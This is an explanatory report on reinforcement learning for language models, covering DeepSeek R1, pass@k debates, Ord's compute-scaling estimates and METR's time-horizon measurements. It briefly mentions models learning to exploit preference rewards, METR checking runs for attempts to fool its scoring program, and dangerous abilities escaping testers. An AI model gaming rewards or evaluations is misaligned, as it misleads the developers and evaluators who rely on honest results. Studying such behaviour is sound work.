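R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, more rounds of training and some preference training. R1's AIME score was only slightly higher, at 79.8%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers users would prefer, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 steps because the model could learn to exploit them with longer training.

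### Why RL needed a base model

RL has nothing to strengthen until an attempt succeeds, and a network that starts with random parameters would almost never solve one of these questions. But if a base model has a 15.6% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

A base model can still be too weak for RL to help much. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* collects results that also show how much the starting model matters. DeepSeek's RL brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, and another group's improved method brought it to 60.4%. But DeepSeek got 72.6% from the same base model by training it to copy R1's written solutions, a technique called distillation. Another group then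 applied RL to the distilled model and raised its score to 79.7%.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in small chess-playing language models, whose scores after RL were closely related to their pre-training loss.

R1-Zero is weak evidence about learning from reward alone, because its base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

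### Did RL add ability or bring it out?

Suppose a trained model reliably solves a problem that its base model usually gets wrong. RL may have taught it a new method, or it may have made a rare good answer common. Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving the base model many attempts. The measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

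pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. RL raises its success rate on the first to 60% but lowers it on the second to 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how GRPO training changed the results of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

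| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and its base model could solve all of those and four more. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain such results. They concluded that RL, as developers then used it, did not take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Distillation did, because the model could learn new methods from a stronger one.

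Some researchers replied that the RL training had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 study that Abdulsalam and colleagues discuss, argued that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails even with very many attempts.

Pass@256 can also fall while a model is gaining new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a question in even one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that question is probably already close to 100%. More training on the question can hardly raise that figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the last three-quarters of training raised average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

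During that training, the model also began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. This could be partly luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on questions that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, using a method that, unlike GRPO, penalises wrong attempts even when the whole group fails. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, but the gains were modest. With a refined version of the method, the model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, up from 16, but its pass@256 barely changed on three other benchmarks.

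Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the best evidence that RL can add ability, because they knew exactly what their model had been trained on. They pre-trained a small network on puzzles with rules for replacing strings of letters. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". RL rewarded the network for reaching a target letter, under a length limit too short for solving the harder puzzles one rule at a time.

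On the two hardest levels, the pre-trained network solved none of 32 puzzles, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a", which had never appeared as a single step in its pre-training.

A similar experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, to simplify logic circuits. Before RL, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts at each. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, and got it right on 7 of 9 circuits. The length limit created the difficulty in both experiments, so RL taught the models a quicker way to do what they could already do in small steps. This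 is a new skill, but a much smaller advance than inventing a new kind of mathematics.

### When RL can build something new

The two sides may disagree partly because they studied models at different stages. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) suggests measuring how often the model produces a complete solution before RL begins, and whether it can carry out each step when given that step separately. If it can do both, RL mostly makes it produce those solutions more often. If it can carry out the steps but almost never combines them, RL might build a new solution, provided some attempts succeed.

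That condition can be hard to meet. Suppose a model carries out each of six operations perfectly but has only a 5% chance of choosing the right one each time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 64 million attempts, so GRPO will almost certainly have no success to learn from. In experiments with three small models, Qu found that RL could fail even when the model had mastered every step. A modest number of examples of how to combine the steps was enough for RL to produce large gains.

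Partial credit can also get learning started. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters could not fully solve any of a family of programming puzzles. The researchers first rewarded it according to how many tests its programs passed, then only for passing all of them. For about 450 training steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of its attempts passed every test. Then it suddenly found the key strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

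Shen and colleagues found that a single RL training run in chess affected easy and hard puzzles differently. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. This may be why RL raised pass@1 while pass@16 barely changed in the larger models.

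Measurements inside models are similarly mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 patterns of activity linked to reasoning that were negligible early in RL and significant by the end. It also found other patterns that the base model already had and that RL only amplified. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that RL did not improve how a 1-billion-parameter model represented reasoning mistakes internally. But the model's score on school mathematics rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain.

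Even if RL only makes existing skills more reliable, it can make new tasks possible, because mistakes accumulate over long tasks. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Retrying with the base model is a poor substitute, because it takes far more computation and someone still has to pick out the attempt that worked.

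The dispute matters more for how long progress can continue. If RL only brings out existing ability, its benefits will shrink as the model becomes reliable at everything it could already do occasionally, and further progress will depend on better base models.

### Did the combination arrive first?

The 2022 forecast from the copyright discussion, that a combination might need only intermediate levels of both abilities, has held up well so far. R1-Zero is an example. Its base model failed about five out of six AIME problems, and its RL method, GRPO, was crude compared with EfficientZero's because it has no learned model of the environment and does not search ahead. Together they still produced a model that beat the average competitor.

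The order has also matched the forecast. Language models trained with RL now complete long software jobs and learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. No program that learned from reward alone has shown comparable breadth. It is less certain that pure simulation would have taken longer, since developers never found its limits. The success of combining language models with RL also drew away money and researchers that might have advanced the other two routes.

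The forecast was about AGI, however, and researchers disagree about how close language models trained with RL are to it. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said that RL already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said that models are still limited by poor judgement and an inability to check their own work well enough. He argued that a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive.

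OpenAI's researchers seem to find language models trained with reinforcement learning increasingly useful. In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, cited OpenAI figures showing that its researchers' spending on Codex was doubling every month. He cautioned that some of the increase might come from researchers switching to Codex from ChatGPT, and did not consider it strong evidence that AI research would soon be fully automated.

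## How far can more reinforcement learning compute carry progress?

RL began as a tiny part of the cost of training a language model, so developers could increase it cheaply. Doing ten times as much RL adds only 9% to the total computation if RL starts at 1% of pre-training, but makes the total 5.5 times larger if RL already takes as much computation as pre-training. In late 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that leading developers had already made nearly all the cheap increases, and that further ones would improve models too little to justify the cost.

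### How much can a model learn from one attempt?

During pre-training, a model receives the right answer at every token, but during RL with verifiable rewards, it may write thousands of tokens and then receive only a pass or fail. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) measures this difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

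If a model passes with probability p, the result of an attempt carries, on average,

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information if the model passes half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it passes 1% of the time, because failure is then the expected result. An essay by the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview series about AI, compares this with showing the model the right answer, which carries −log₂(p) bits, where p is the pass rate.

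| Success rate | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

According to the essay, each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. A model that starts with one success in 100,000 attempts would therefore learn almost nothing from RL during most of the computation needed to reach one success in two.

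Longer attempts reduce the information RL supplies per token. Ord estimated that a token carries about 3 bits late in pre-training. Reasoning attempts in 2025 often ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so RL supplied less than 0.0001 bits per token. On software tasks that take a person an hour or two, an attempt might run to a million tokens, so RL would supply roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same computation.

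These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord gave reasons the gap might matter less than it seems. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit. Much of what a model learns in pre-training is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) expands that last point into a full reply. RL can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which would be far too few if only the number of bits mattered. According to the essay, most of the bits in pre-training concern details that don't affect whether a task succeeds, while every bit of reward concerns success. Suppose a model already knows 1,024 ways to approach a kind of problem, and only one of them works. Picking out that one takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), but teaching the model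 the method from scratch might take many thousands.

The essay also points out that RL works better than rejection fine-tuning, even though rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy successful attempts and so gives it a target at every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information in them is which ones passed.

The reply explains why RL works so well on a strong base model, but it also implies that RL can't do as much without one. A few well-targeted bits of information can select and refine abilities a model nearly has, but they aren't enough to teach it a language. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from the reward, including how to interpret images, which may be why they needed so much practice. Ord guessed that the shortage of bits would make models narrower, with great skill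 on the tasks developers chose for RL and less improvement elsewhere.

### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

Ord's other argument starts from a chart OpenAI released when it announced o1, showing the model's scores on the AIME mathematics competition. Increasing RL compute roughly 100-fold raised the score from about 33% to 66%. A similar increase in test-time compute, which is the computation a trained model spends on a task, raised it from about 20% to 80%.

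Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for test-time compute and about 16 for RL compute. At that rate, RL needs nearly four tenfold increases to add the 60 points that test-time compute adds with two. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord rounded this to a rule that matching a 100-fold increase in test-time compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later OpenAI chart fitted this rule, showing that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised models' scores from about 26% to 88% on a version of the same test.

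Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. Two earlier studies had estimated that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute. A gain of that size would take a million times more RL compute under Ord's rule.

Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that RL was using about as much compute as pre-training. Another millionfold increase from there would take about five years of the world's electricity production. In a later version of the argument, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord allowed for a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase, which might bring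 "another jump or two in reasoning ability".

If nothing replaces the lost growth, timelines get longer. Ord thought pre-training growth had stalled, which left test-time compute as the main thing to increase. He had already argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that RL helps mainly by helping models make good use of longer reasoning. A company can spread the cost of training over more users, but it pays for test-time compute every time someone uses the model. In the discussion under *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord noted that many people pay about a dollar a day for AI, but few could pay $1,000. He expected progress to slow, though his main claim was only that growth in compute would contribute less to it. Something else, such as automated AI research, might make up the difference.

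*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) quantified a similar concern. It assumed that progress on long tasks depends on growth in compute, and used OpenAI's projections of its future compute. Under these assumptions, models would first be able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the existing trend implied. But the calculation also assumes that AI research can't keep accelerating without more compute, and the possibility that it can is one of the main reasons people give for short timelines.

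### How reliable is the estimate?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) objects that Ord's evidence is thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts that had no numbers on the compute axis. A labelled version of the o1 chart later confirmed the 100-fold ranges, but the training curves still come from a single company and one kind of test.

A modest error in the slope, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, greatly changes how much compute is needed. If a better RL method doubled the slope, matching a 100-fold rise in test-time compute would take 100 times more RL compute, rather than 10,000 times. A gain the size of a GPT generation would take 1,000 times more, rather than a million. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although with much less compute than OpenAI used. It also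 suspects that OpenAI hadn't tried very hard to make RL efficient while RL was such a small part of the cost.

A commenter on Ord's post pointed out that his argument about RL's inefficiency does not by itself explain the shallower slope he describes. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pre-training for the same result, its curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right but keep the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if that multiple grew as training continued. That could happen if harder tasks need longer attempts, since each attempt still ends in a single pass or fail.

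Another commenter argued that RL and test-time compute aren't interchangeable, because RL raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, provides some support for this, reporting reason to believe that new models can reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones, however much was spent. Epoch AI agrees that RL makes new tasks possible, but accepts Ord's point that models usually need long outputs to complete them. It also agrees that for tasks a model can already do with enough thinking, extra thinking often takes less compute than extra RL.

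The two sides also disagree about how long high costs last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as smaller models catch up, reasoning gets shorter and chips improve. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Ord expected efficiency to improve about threefold a year. At his rate, it would take six years to offset a 1,000-fold increase in the cost of an answer, compared with three or four at Epoch AI's. Epoch AI cautions that its estimate relies on benchmarks, which tend to overstate the ability of small models trained to copy larger ones.

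Total cost can also rise because models now do larger tasks, and Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that these would cost more with human workers too. If a model costs ten times as much to run on a job that takes a person ten times as long, it hasn't become more expensive relative to the person. Customers would have reason to pay the higher price, as one of Ord's commenters expected.

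### A curve with a ceiling

Scores can't rise in a straight line forever, because no score can exceed 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how scores level off as compute increases. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on reinforcement learning experiments. In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held out of training.

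The score R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

- **C** is the RL compute used so far, and **R₀** is the score before RL.
- **A** is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- **M** is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- **B** sets how steeply the score rises around the midpoint.

Suppose a model starts at a score of 0.2, with a ceiling of A = 0.6 and a steepness of B = 1. At the midpoint, its score is 0.2 + 0.4 ÷ 2, or 0.4. With ten times as much compute as at the midpoint, its score is 0.2 + 0.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.56. The table also shows the results for a steeper curve or a higher ceiling.

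| Compute relative to midpoint | A = 0.6, B = 1 | A = 0.6, B = 2 | A = 0.7, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the first case, the tenfold increase after the midpoint adds 16 points, and the next one adds only 3. A steeper curve reaches the same ceiling sooner.

Khatri and colleagues found that different RL methods had different ceilings, sometimes because of small details. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Using a different formula to update the model or starting with a larger model also raised it substantially. Other changes, such as the order of training problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that did well with little compute had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared only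 short training runs could choose the wrong method.

They combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run to predict the model's scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the actual scores matched closely. Such a prediction is useful for a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but it covers only a doubling of compute, far less than the 10,000-fold increases in Ord's argument. Predictions can work over a wider range in pure RL. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* accurately predicted results in two games for training runs with up to 100 times more compute.

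A ceiling is a harder limit than a shallow slope, because more compute can't get past it. But each ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues, for example, trained repeatedly on about 53,000 problems. A developer who nears the ceiling can collect more varied problems or start again from a better base model.

### Splitting compute between pre-training and RL

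Shen and colleagues used their chess models to study how much a better base model helps. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, and fitted the scores on chess puzzles to this formula:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C₀)

L is the loss after pre-training, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pre-training tokens. C is the RL compute, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score the model would reach with the reference amount of RL compute. The second term adds g points for each tenfold increase above that amount, or subtracts g points for each tenfold decrease below it.

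Pre-training improves both terms. A lower pre-training loss means a higher score for the same amount of RL, and more pre-training tokens mean a larger gain from each increase in RL. In an invented example, the reference amount of RL brings a well-trained base model to 50% and a poorly trained one to 35%. Each tenfold increase in RL adds 6 points to the better model's score and 4 to the other's. With a hundredth of the reference amount, they would score 38% and 27%, so more RL widens the gap from 11 points to 15.

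With a small compute budget, the best split put nearly everything into pre-training. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When Shen and colleagues also used the formula to choose the model size, RL's share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These splits were best for success on a single attempt, but for success within 16 attempts, extra pre-training was often a better use of compute than extra RL.

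They found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematics. Versions with more pre-training scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster. But they warn against applying the chess percentages to language models in general. Their models were small, each puzzle had only one accepted solution, and the straight-line formula holds only while scores are well below their ceiling.

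Ord's estimate was for increasing RL compute alone. If the chess pattern holds for leading models, developers would do better to increase pre-training and RL together, and each would make the other more productive. That would still be expensive, but it wouldn't require a millionfold increase in either.

### The jump that didn't come in 2025

The rapid growth of RL in 2025 tested whether more compute would cause a sudden improvement. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought at the start of the year that it might. He imagined that by August, models would complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours.

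In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), Greenblatt found that progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without a very large jump. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Some people replied that developers had scaled up RL with poor environments, and that progress would jump once companies had good ones. Greenblatt answered in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that better environments had probably caused much of the progress in 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already included their effect. Steady trends in AI are the sum of many advances, each of which can feel like a breakthrough to the people working on it. He made a similar point about companies that make mistakes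 in their largest training runs. Even if fixing the mistakes quadrupled effective compute, that would amount to only about half a year of progress.

Greenblatt still expected environments to matter a great deal. At $1,000 each, a billion dollars would buy a million of them, and Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments in a year. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said environments had become much better than in 2024, mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and were using AI to build them. It is hard to tell how much of the progress since 2025 came from better environments, because developers were also improving their algorithms and adding compute.

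### Thinking for longer than in training

A model might also benefit from using more computation on a task than it ever used in training. Tillman (2026) calls this *compute extrapolation* in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose a model trains with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task. Without compute extrapolation, its performance stops improving at 100,000 tokens, but with it, the model does even better with a million.

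A few unusually long training tasks could blur the distinction, so Tillman sets the training limit at the amount of compute per task below which 99% of the training compute falls. He describes extrapolation with two numbers. The *ceiling* is how far past the limit performance keeps rising, such as up to 20 times the limit. The *slope* is the gain past the limit divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. If a model scores 50% at the limit, and the trend predicts 70% with ten times more compute, an actual score of 60% gives a slope of 0.5.

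Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his essay appeared in November 2026. Compute extrapolation probably works best in areas such as mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its own progress. Outsiders can't easily verify these claims because they don't know how much compute developers used per task in training.

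If Tillman is right, Ord's argument about bits becomes less serious for long tasks. Practising on 100,000-token attempts gives ten times as many results per token as practising on million-token attempts, and a model that can apply what it learns to longer tasks needs less practice on long attempts. But the cost of using models would matter more, since whoever could afford the most test-time compute would get the best results. Dangerous abilities would also be harder to detect, because they might appear only with a larger budget than the testers had.

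### Did 2026 bear out the pessimists?

Developers rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to RL, but the known figures have risen quickly. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. Six months later, xAI's chart showed about 100% for Grok 4. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the code-editor company Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. The article concludes that the same is now true at the leading laboratories, but a disclosure by one smaller developer is weak evidence for that. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably using close to equal amounts of compute for RL and pre-training, but none of the three has published figures that would confirm this.

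RL's share of the cost is probably larger than its share of the computation. A model undergoing RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints, each operation costs twice as much in RL, so a developer that divides its computation equally between the two spends two-thirds of the money on RL.

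Progress continued in 2026. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that increases in RL compute were producing major gains. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, longer than the eight hours Greenblatt had hoped to see in 2025. In his 2026 interview, Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. The previous August, he had put the chance of this happening by the start of 2033 at slightly below 50%.

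A forecast that progress would slow sharply as soon as RL caught up with pre-training therefore looks wrong. Ord's forecast was more careful, since he allowed for one or two more jumps, and nobody has published results that test his 10,000-fold estimate at the scale of the leading models. But the easy increases seem to be ending. RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3 because developers could give RL a larger share of their existing compute. Once that share is large, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total compute.

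## How is success on long tasks measured, and what does the trend predict?

Progress on long tasks may slow if developers are running out of cheap ways to increase RL. Researchers usually track this progress with the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's estimates had reached about a working week by November 2026. If the trend continues, the time horizon will reach a month between May 2027 and January 2028, depending on how fast it doubles.

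### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people succeed, one in four hours and the other in nine, the length is √(4 × 9), or six hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results.

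METR then runs the AI system on each task six times and checks suspicious runs for attempts to fool the scoring program. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success at each task length. One way to write the curve is

odds of success = (h/t)^k

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. On a 30-minute task, the odds are 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. On an eight-hour task, the chance is only 20%.

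A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the system works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that the system can do half of what an employee does in two hours, because METR's experts come to each task with little background, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Horizons also differ between fields by orders of magnitude, as METR (2026) warned in a note on the measure's limitations.

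### Why success falls with length

In 2025 Toby Ord, whose estimates of RL's efficiency appear in the previous section, proposed a simple model of the decline. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake during every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. Its success rate is then

S = 2^(−t/T50)

where t is the length of the task and T50 is the 50% horizon. Setting S to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × T50, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one. The 99% horizon is only 1.4% of it. A system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 80% reliable on 13-hour tasks and 99% reliable on 35-minute ones.

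| Task length relative to 50% horizon | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on a logistic curve with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 92% | 89% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 80% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |

The constant failure rate can't be the same for every task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its estimated horizon at the time. In six attempts at each task, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every attempt, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of tasks.

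Some tasks are therefore much harder for AI than others of the same length. The average success rate can still fall smoothly as tasks get longer. If failure rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, the average is exactly the logistic curve in the table, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. The variation between tasks also affects how much it helps to run an agent again after it fails. If every task had the same failure rate, a few more attempts would usually work, but on a third of these tasks GPT-5 failed every time METR ran it.

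### From seven months to less than four

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The published version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up towards the end of that period.

In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but it was 131 days, or just over four months, for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

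METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer tasks alongside other tests of models' ability to do AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

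The table gives METR's estimates for earlier models. Those up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January update, the next from *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, and the last from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
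| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models failed. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The shortage of harder tasks is why the top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom. In May, METR added a warning that its estimates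 above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks extend the measurable range, but they are expensive to build and time. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expected the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length, and thought the results would mean less because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours aren't self-contained.

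The logistic curve can also fit badly when there are few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR's original estimate of its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The essay argues against drawing large conclusions about AGI from only 14 samples.

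Errors in the human times have less effect on the trend than on the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for these errors. For example, METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

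The trend's slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest experts. Those tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR recorded, so recent models' horizons would be understated relative to older models', and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that multiplying a task's length by ten always adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The 89-day doubling time therefore probably overstates the pace of progress, since GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a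 horizon of only about five minutes. This effect can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a horizon of an hour.

### From a week to a month

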